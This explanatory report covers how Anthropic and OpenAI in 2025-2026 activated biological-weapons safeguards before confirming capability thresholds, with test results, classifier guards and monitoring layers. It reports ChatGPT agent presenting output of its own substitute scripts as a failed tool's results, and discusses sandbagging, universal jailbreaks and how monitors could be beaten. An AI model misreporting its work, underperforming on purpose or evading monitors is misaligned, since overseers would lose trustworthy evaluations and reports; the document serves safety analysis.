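# Why frontier AI developers sometimes activate safeguards before a capability threshold is shown to be crossed

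## What is a capability threshold, and why might a developer avoid crossing one?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, many of these companies have published safety frameworks, policies that explain how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they will apply at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

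Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. X is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that the developer defines in advance. The developer also runs the tests that determine whether a model has reached X, and because it would have to pay for Y, it has a reason not to find X. Yet in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both activated their stronger safeguards for new models while saying they had not established that the models had crossed the threshold.

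### From a threat to a safeguard

Biological weapons are the best-developed example, and they were the deciding concern in the 2025 decisions. Both companies worry most that a person with some scientific training but no specialist experience could use a model to make a weapon they couldn't have made otherwise. There are far more such people than expert weapon-makers, so a model that helped them could greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

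A threshold defines this threat in terms of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the relevant threshold CBRN-3, after "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear". A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (the policy's example is an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the corresponding level High. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

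"Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same novice could have done without the model. Researchers call the difference uplift. OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as AI models become ordinary tools. Neither company's definition includes a number, so whether a model crosses the threshold depends largely on how "significantly" and "meaningful" are interpreted.

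Each company also has a higher level. Anthropic's CBRN-4 concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. OpenAI's Critical level in biology covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says more generally that High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones.

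The most direct test would be to give novices a model and see whether they can build a weapon, but nobody can do this legally or safely, so developers use substitutes. They ask models expert questions about laboratory work, have specialists probe them for dangerous advice, or run uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. OpenAI tests whether a model can help at five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. It starts with automated tests that have pre-set warning scores and can add slower investigations, including laboratory studies. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could keep its ordinary safeguards only if it did more than run tests. It had to map the likely routes to harm, show strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try hard to draw those skills out, and forecast whether results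 would improve before the next round of testing.

Company executives make the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, received a written report and made the final decision. If they chose to deploy, they had to share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. Both companies provide for outside advice, but neither gives an outsider the deciding vote.

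Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its models before May 2025 ran under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse harmful requests and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. The CBRN-3 threshold required ASL-3, which has two parts. One protects against misuse, in practice largely through classifier guards, which are separate models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and other attackers, except state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. OpenAI similarly requires protection against misuse and stronger security before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further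 development until it had specified them.

These rules applied in mid-2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April 2026.

### The reason not to find a crossing

If Anthropic found that a model had crossed the threshold before the required safeguards were ready, version 2.2 allowed it to use temporary measures that gave the same level of protection. If it could not do that, it had promised to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one or, if the problem was security, to delete the weights. It would also pause the training of comparable or stronger models until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest of these steps, but the company could in principle lose a product if it found that a model had crossed the threshold.

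A developer that promises not to release a model with a certain capability without specific safeguards can keep that promise either by building the safeguards or by concluding that the model lacks the capability. Building the safeguards takes engineers, months of work and some patience from customers, while the conclusion takes only a paragraph in a report, approved by people who are also responsible for the product launch.

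The designers of these policies counted on companies to build the required safeguards. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes the original hope as a "forcing function", in which a company that has publicly said safety requires a safeguard will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of not having it.

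People also worried, eventually including some at Anthropic, that a developer might avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists this among the reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare them reached. Karnofsky also reports, from inside the company, that the assessment of risk felt "subject to distortive pressures" as staff prepared for ASL-4.

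This testimony is unusually direct, but it calls for some caution. Karnofsky was writing about the level above ASL-3 and believed the company could not reach it in the time available without something like a pause. Karnofsky was also defending a decision to loosen the policy, and so had a motive to dwell on the old version's faults. The testimony shows that people at the company felt the pressure, but not whether it changed any finding.

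Outside checks that might counter the pressure are limited. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study graded only documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks remain limited, and that no standard external audit exists.

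### What avoidance could look like

Threshold avoidance means testing, interpreting results or rewriting rules so that the company never has to declare that a threshold has been crossed. This can involve outright lying, but the other forms are more interesting because people can engage in them while believing they are being reasonable.

A model's score on a capability test depends heavily on the testers' effort, including the prompts they write, the software tools they connect to the model, and whether they first remove its habit of refusing dangerous questions. Testers call this work elicitation, and too little of it can make a capable model look harmless. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) raises the more extreme possibility that a developer with an incentive to make its system look less capable might deliberately train it to do badly. Scores can also be low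 when nobody intends it. Bengio and colleagues note reports that outsiders, by connecting better tools, have drawn more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. Anthropic and OpenAI both had rules against weak elicitation. Anthropic required tests on versions of a model without safety training, and OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Each company still judges how much effort is enough.

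The timing of tests can also help a developer avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) called for a full assessment when a model was roughly four times ahead of the last one fully assessed, on a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or when six months of improvements in elicitation had built up. If neither condition was met, the company could release a model based on older results, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer chose to order new tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the company's 2024 revision, favours testing the final model before release as systems become more dangerous, but concedes that this is costly, delays the launch and encourages companies to rush. Staff are also likely to hope that a test in the last week before an announced release won't find a dangerous capability.

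Developers have the most discretion when interpreting test results. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. One reader could reasonably conclude that such a model could plainly help a novice, while another could reasonably answer that fixing a protocol on paper is very different from obtaining a pathogen and growing it. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. A company inclined to avoid a threshold could stay in this zone for a long time. OpenAI's framework leaves the final determination to "holistic judgment", which is probably unavoidable with evidence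 of this quality but is also very hard for an outsider to dispute.

Finally, a company can change its rules by moving the threshold, narrowing the list of dangers it tracks, or making the safeguards easier to meet. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. According to Anthropic's version history, earlier versions of its policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 broadened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders more generally. It took effect in May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first activated ASL-3.

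The timing looks bad, but there is a possible innocent explanation. Karnofsky recalls confusion among staff about whether the standard was ever meant to stop skilled employees with authorised access, and considers that goal unrealistic for the time available. OpenAI's framework is flexible in a different way. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

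Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish change logs, which helps, but the logs give only the changes and the company's stated reasons, and a company can give the same reason for a convenient change as for an honest correction. Critics in the discussion under Karnofsky's post were harsher, concluding that a company that can rewrite its commitment at any time has not committed itself to anything.

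### Safeguards without a finding

In 2025, precautionary activation happened instead. Here the term means that a developer applies the safeguards a threshold requires while stating that nobody has shown that the model has crossed it.

Activating safeguards as a precaution differs from activating them after a definite finding, when the developer has concluded that the model has the dangerous capability. It also differs from preparation. Under OpenAI's framework, the company starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination. A company that has built a classifier guard but left it switched off has only prepared. Once activated, the guard runs on the released model, where it can block someone trying to make a weapon but can also frustrate legitimate biologists.

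Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models in 2025, either after early warnings or because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5. Google DeepMind, which runs early-warning tests with separate alert levels, added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became its first model to reach the alert level for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI has since used the same wording outside biology, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model called Astra.

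In 2025, the companies applied safeguards even though their biology results were unclear and they could easily have interpreted them in their own favor. A simple avoidance theory predicts the opposite, that a developer with unclear results will carry on as before. These cases are more informative than clear crossings would have been. If the tests had shown beyond dispute that a model could walk a novice through making a weapon, denial would have been difficult, and activating safeguards would have revealed little about how the company handles temptation.

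This evidence is not enough to reject the theory, however. Developers announce precautionary activations, but successful avoidance looks from the outside like an ordinary model released under ordinary safeguards, so a list of known cases will overstate how often developers choose caution. All the 2025 cases also concern chemical and biological risk, where Anthropic later judged that it had met its standard at reasonable cost. A modest cost should create only a weak incentive for avoidance, and company rules that put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe may have weakened it further.

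By activating safeguards as a precaution, the companies conceded less than they would have by finding that a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, but it now says that its own uncertainty made its case weak. It applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without giving the rest of the industry a clear statement that a dangerous threshold had been crossed.

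## What did Anthropic do when it could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4?

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Claude Opus 4, under ASL-2 because it judged the model to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected a coming model to approach or cross the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

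Anthropic said it wanted to be ready to apply the safeguards before a model might require them, and that it wanted to start early because it expected to refine them over time. Neither reason depends on a test result. Because Anthropic had already decided to run the safeguards, it had much less to gain from a reassuring score, and so less reason than usual to interpret its next model's tests generously. The evidence for this order of events is mostly the company's own account, but earlier public statements partly support it. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, and said its teams were already building them.

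On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It called the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary and provisional action" and said it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold.

### What the biology tests found

Soon afterwards, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. Anthropic reported its test results in the Claude 4 system card, which it published with the models.

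Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A model that does badly on a rule-out test almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability. A rule-in test is harder, and a model that does well on it probably has the capability. Rule-in tests usually need human volunteers and take much more work, so the company concentrated on ruling the thresholds out. A model that does well on a rule-out test may or may not have the capability, so the testing was much better suited to showing that a model was safe, or leaving the question open, than to showing that it was dangerous.

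The closest Anthropic came to a direct test was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had such a trial.

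The control group scored 25 per cent on average, compared with 42 per cent for the group using Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for the group using Opus 4. The Opus 4 group therefore scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic's threat analysis had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the level of significant additional risk at 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Read literally, Opus 4 was within the acceptable limit. Every participant also made at least one critical error, and Anthropic considered writing a plan a much weaker test than carrying it out.

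Anthropic still concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3, and the figures support that conclusion. The averages for the control and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the uplift would have been about 2.9, which is above the limit. The upper level was of little use here because five times the control group's score would have been 125 per cent.

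The other tests pointed in several directions.

| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Rules out below 50%; rules in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
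| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Getting past DNA suppliers' screening | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory skills benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Close on three |

Opus 4 did exceed Anthropic's thresholds on some tests. It beat the virologists on the questions with images, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic no longer considered that test informative. Its score of 83 per cent on the first virology task is harder to dismiss, because it was above the level Anthropic had chosen for ruling the capability in. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the knowledge questions, though Anthropic had little confidence in the grading.

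Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days testing the models. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps toward a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic published results that a developer wanting to stay under ASL-2 could have emphasized. The uplift was below the company's own limit, every plan contained critical errors, and the score on the knowledge questions was flat. Few outsiders could have shown that such a developer was wrong. Anthropic instead concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3. It did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, although its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, came close to saying so in public. In remarks to TIME magazine that appear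 in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to make a virus like the one behind Covid.

Several gaps in the evidence would have made a firm finding hard to defend. Anthropic did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with written knowledge, though it had funded longer studies to help find out. It also relied on a probabilistic model to estimate real-world danger from test scores. The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the decision was in practice about biological weapons, because Anthropic ran no tests of its own for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and relied on government partners in Britain and the United States for those.

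Sonnet 4 was a less clear case because both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, which called for additional evaluation under Anthropic's scheme. Anthropic observed that the model remained below the rule-in level. For Opus 4, however, it had asked whether it could rule the threshold out, and Sonnet 4's scores on these tasks were not low enough to do that. The uplift trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change its conclusion.

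Ruling out the threshold for Sonnet 4 is still defensible. The specialists found the model about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its uplift of 1.70 was far from the limit. Some critics nevertheless doubted that anyone could rule the threshold out on evidence this weak. If the incentive to avoid a threshold affected any finding in May 2025, it more likely affected the one about Sonnet 4 than the one about Opus 4.

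### What Anthropic switched on

The safeguards against misuse centered on classifier guards, which could block an answer as Opus 4 produced it. To train them, Anthropic generated artificial examples of three kinds of use: prohibited, acceptable but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless. At first the guards covered only biological weapons, though the company was considering adding other weapons. It expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computation.

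Anthropic's safeguards mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all of a model's defences. Its advisers had told it that building a weapon takes long, repeated help, so a jailbreak that works once is much less dangerous than one that keeps working. The company therefore did not try to stop people from getting single, commonly available facts.

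Anthropic supplemented the classifier guards with slower monitoring, which could analyse conversations more thoroughly but couldn't interrupt them. It also ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. An earlier version of the bounty, which tested the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it could fix. Specialist firms watched public forums and black markets for others. When a new jailbreak surfaced, Anthropic planned to generate many variations on it and retrain the classifiers within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could receive exemptions from some of the blocking.

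To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. The most unusual limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because a large model's weights are an enormous file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company a better chance of noticing. This control was still preliminary. Another control required an employee who wanted access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. The company also allowed only approved software on staff computers and tightened its review of changes to sensitive code.

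Under the ASL-3 standard, 5 to 10 per cent of employees were expected to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent, a figure that included "security-adjacent" jobs. Anthropic said the first version of its safeguards would almost certainly be imperfect, but believed they met the standard.

### The standard changed eight days earlier

Anthropic met a slightly different standard from the one it had at the start of the month. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May, amended a footnote to exclude more insiders (employees who might steal the weights) from the standard's scope.

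The footnote classifies employees by their access to systems that process model weights. ASL-3 still covers theft by "basic" insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to these systems. It does not cover theft by "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends only on access, an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would count as sophisticated.

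Critics noticed the change within days and pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees it excluded, which could be a large share of the technical staff. They also argued that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that leaves out the employees with the most access can hardly be well protected against organised crime, as ASL-3 requires. They suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because its security did not meet the old one.

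Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". According to the critics' summary, it argued that stolen weights account for little of the danger from novices, and that the risks at its first threshold for automated AI research do not depend on theft. The first claim fits poorly with the activation report, where Anthropic warned that thieves could run a stolen model without monitoring and so get the unlimited, repeated help that its biological threat model is about. A novice could benefit from weights that someone else stole and passed on.

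Anthropic has a better reply to the concern about a hijacked account, because two-person approval means that one compromised account should not be enough to steal the model's weights, and the limits on outbound data apply no matter who is sending it. Anthropic also promised more protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether its security would have met the earlier wording. The critics allowed for innocent possibilities, such as temporary measures that satisfied the old rule but cost too much to keep. Still, by its own account, Anthropic had decided months earlier to treat its next top model as though it might be dangerous, and it did. Shortly before doing so, it made the required security easier to achieve. If there was pressure to avoid a cost, it may have influenced the definition of the safeguards, which fewer people were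 watching, rather than the finding about the model.

### The promise to define ASL-4 first

On the day of the release, Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, accused Anthropic of dropping an older promise. In 2023 the company had committed to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, including both the capabilities that would mark the new level and the "warning sign" tests for them. This was sensible, because a company that reaches one level of danger should already know where the next one starts. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without a full definition of ASL-4 in its policy.

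A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could rewrite its commitments whenever it liked, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose changes and the board must approve them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete answered that the Trust appeared to be behind schedule in appointing directors.

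Each side has a point. The policy included CBRN-4, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against it. But on safeguards, Anthropic said only that it expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 standards, which it would explain "in a future update". The charge of secrecy is weaker than the charge of retreat, because Anthropic had recorded the change in a changelog, though not in the summary on its website. Obsolete amended its article to say so. In March 2025, Anthropic had also added a commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

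The missing tests matter because the decision in May depended on ruling out ASL-4. Anthropic described its work on the ASL-4 threat as preliminary. One outside expert questioned the model over two days, and Anthropic also used a set of creative biology questions that it considered only weak evidence. The model scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. Opus 4 had barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this area, so the conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had less evidence than its 2023 promise would have required.

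One reader of the article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model. This is a fair question about precautionary activation in general, because a promise that takes effect when a model crosses a threshold becomes hard to enforce if the developer applies the safeguards without determining whether the model has crossed it.

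### A provisional measure that stayed

Anthropic wrote that it might "remove or adjust" the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It does not appear to have done so. The model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public page about its practices, show no return to ASL-2 for Opus 4 as of October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company has since retired Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1.

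When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, four months after Opus 4, it said it still had not determined whether Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 had definitively passed the threshold. It gave Sonnet 4.5 the same safeguards on the same provisional terms. The following month it released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2. It argued in part that Haiku 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4 on most evaluations, so it was now using its debatable verdict on Sonnet 4 to judge later models.

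Anthropic later released Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 between November 2025 and February 2026. By then the harder question was whether it could still rule out ASL-4. Anthropic rewrote its policy that February, and by July the current version was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In its model summaries since the rewrite, the company has used "CB-1" for the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It treats its 2026 models as having this capability and applies matching safeguards.

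Anthropic has not consistently used the cautious word "treats". In June 2026 it wrote of Claude Sonnet 5, "We think it is capable" of giving significant help of this kind. That month it also said that Claude Mythos 5 had capabilities in areas including biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". But in July, when it released Claude Opus 5, it said it was difficult to be fully confident whether any model passed the basic weapons threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the two earlier statements, but the safeguards in this area did not depend on which was right.

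In October 2026 Anthropic extended the same kind of precautionary safeguards to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed. It relied on automated tests, with no human trial, because the model was not among its most capable. Applying these safeguards had become almost routine, though Anthropic had once needed extensive evidence to justify them for its strongest model. It had still not said publicly whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

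## What did OpenAI do when it treated its models as High in biology?

OpenAI took the same step as Anthropic about two months later, after giving public notice. On 18 June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company said it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. It admitted that its tests relied on hard-to-check assumptions about how people make biological weapons and could not definitively predict misuse. But it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

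Some of the safeguards OpenAI described were already running. It trained its models to refuse openly harmful requests and to give only general answers to dual-use questions (those with both peaceful and dangerous applications, such as how to run a virology experiment). Monitoring systems looked for dangerous biology in every product built on its top models and blocked answers that seemed unsafe. Human reviewers could suspend accounts. OpenAI tested these defences by pairing biologists with people skilled at breaking AI models, since few people are good at both. It had put early versions of the full set of safeguards on several existing models, including o3, which it still placed below High.

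OpenAI's post is better evidence of intent than anything Anthropic published before its own decision, because OpenAI made its forecast public a month before it had a launch to justify. But the forecast referred only to "upcoming models", so it did not commit OpenAI to anything about a particular model.

### The launch of ChatGPT agent

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

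OpenAI treated the new model as High because its earlier models were already on the cusp of that level and the new one was slightly better. The company believed that several small improvements together could carry a model over the threshold, even if each looked minor. This reasoning ruled out one of the easier ways to avoid a threshold, which is to compare each model only with the last one and report a small change every time.

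OpenAI's own test results would not have required it to treat the model as High in biology. It ran several of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse.

The agent scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology questions. Every model tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40 per cent, so the test was little help in telling which of them had become dangerous. In another test, models had to say how to fix serious errors in 108 laboratory procedures. The agent did better than OpenAI's other models but scored below 42 per cent, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. A third test covered tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench or from colleagues. The agent beat the 63 per cent scored by a strong individual expert, but not the 80 per cent scored by the experts' consensus answers.

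The agent's web access made these scores harder to interpret. A model that looks up an answer can get a question right without showing that it can reason, and OpenAI treated such answers as contamination. A looked-up answer would be just as useful to an attacker, although a novice with a search engine could in principle find the same page.

Eight people from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested the agent. They found that it did about as well as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required gathering material from many sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also partly completed a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen despite an established control, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. But when it failed to install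 a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

The agent's scores on two of SecureBio's other tests probably understate what it could do. During the tests, it apparently stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. A developer looking for reassurance could have cited those low scores.

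OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts nevertheless thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, who is much closer to the user the High threshold describes.

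### The trial with novices

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but to test its safeguards. The participants were contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They took one with a search engine and other ordinary resources but no AI model, and the other with ChatGPT agent.

On the abrin quiz, people without the agent averaged 44.7 per cent and people with it averaged 50.5 per cent. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were 37.8 and 36.9 per cent. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary). It tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. In this kind of test, values so close to 1 mean that the observed effect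 was well below 0.6 standard deviations, so OpenAI could conclude that the agent had no large effect on the scores. A smaller effect remains possible. The published averages and margins imply an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation for abrin, which the study, with fewer than 50 people in each group, could not distinguish from zero.

The participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards in place. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a novice could have done with an unprotected model, which is what the threshold concerns. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its own trial, so the two companies' results are not comparable. OpenAI's result also does not show that the company was too cautious in July, because the effect may have been weak because the safeguards worked.

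### The reasons Barak and Gu gave

Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that two OpenAI employees defended the decision on social media. Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, wrote that in 2024 people could perhaps say that models only repeated what a search would find, but that this was no longer true. Barak could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

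Barak also explained the focus on biology. Materials for biological weapons are easier to get than those for nuclear ones, so the world relies more on few people having the knowledge and laboratory skill to make such weapons. An AI agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to an expert's.

If adding unneeded safeguards annoys some biologists, but omitting needed ones could help someone start an epidemic, it makes sense to activate safeguards well before the evidence is conclusive. This argument doesn't depend on the agent having crossed the threshold, and Barak didn't claim that it had.

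Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, likewise said that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. But Gu described High as covering models that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". The definition in OpenAI's framework doesn't mention uncertainty. On Gu's reading, a model that might be dangerous enough already counts as High, so calling the decision precautionary adds very little.

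### How the safeguards worked

OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so, like Anthropic, it concentrated on universal jailbreaks and on users who questioned the model repeatedly. It sorted biological content into three classes. The first was help with making weapons, which has almost no legitimate use. The second was high-risk dual-use help, such as practical assistance with altering or growing an organism that can reproduce itself. The third was general scientific explanation, which the model could still give.

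As a first layer of protection, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests in the first class and to withhold actionable detail on dual-use topics. When testers with biosafety-related PhDs tried to get around this training, the model responded safely 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate High. On difficult prompts resembling real traffic, the model responded safely 96.9 per cent of the time and o4-mini 90.5 per cent.

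Next, a fast classifier checked whether the conversation was about biology. It caught 96 per cent of biological content. About a quarter of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology, but this did little harm because flagged content only went on to another check.

A slower reasoning model then decided which class the content belonged to and whether the user could see it. On a deliberately hard set of examples, this monitor caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content, and roughly a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms so that the monitor would miss less. The hard set included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so the monitor probably did better on ordinary traffic, though that is not what a serious attacker would send.

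The two checks covered all use of the agent, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden material could sometimes appear briefly in a summary of the model's reasoning before the system blocked the answer, but expected this to reveal little useful detail.

In the last layer, automated systems and human reviewers looked for people trying to make a weapon, banned their accounts and watched for their return under other names. In extreme cases, OpenAI might notify the police. OpenAI tested this layer on two days of traffic from its own testers. The system flagged every active tester for review, and staff banned them all. However, people who spend two days attacking a model are much easier to notice than someone who spreads the same questions over several months.

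Outside testers found weaknesses before the launch. Sixteen testers with biosafety-related PhDs submitted 179 attempts, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI fixed those cases or reviewed them and judged the content acceptable. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the system. It still found the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a similar way.

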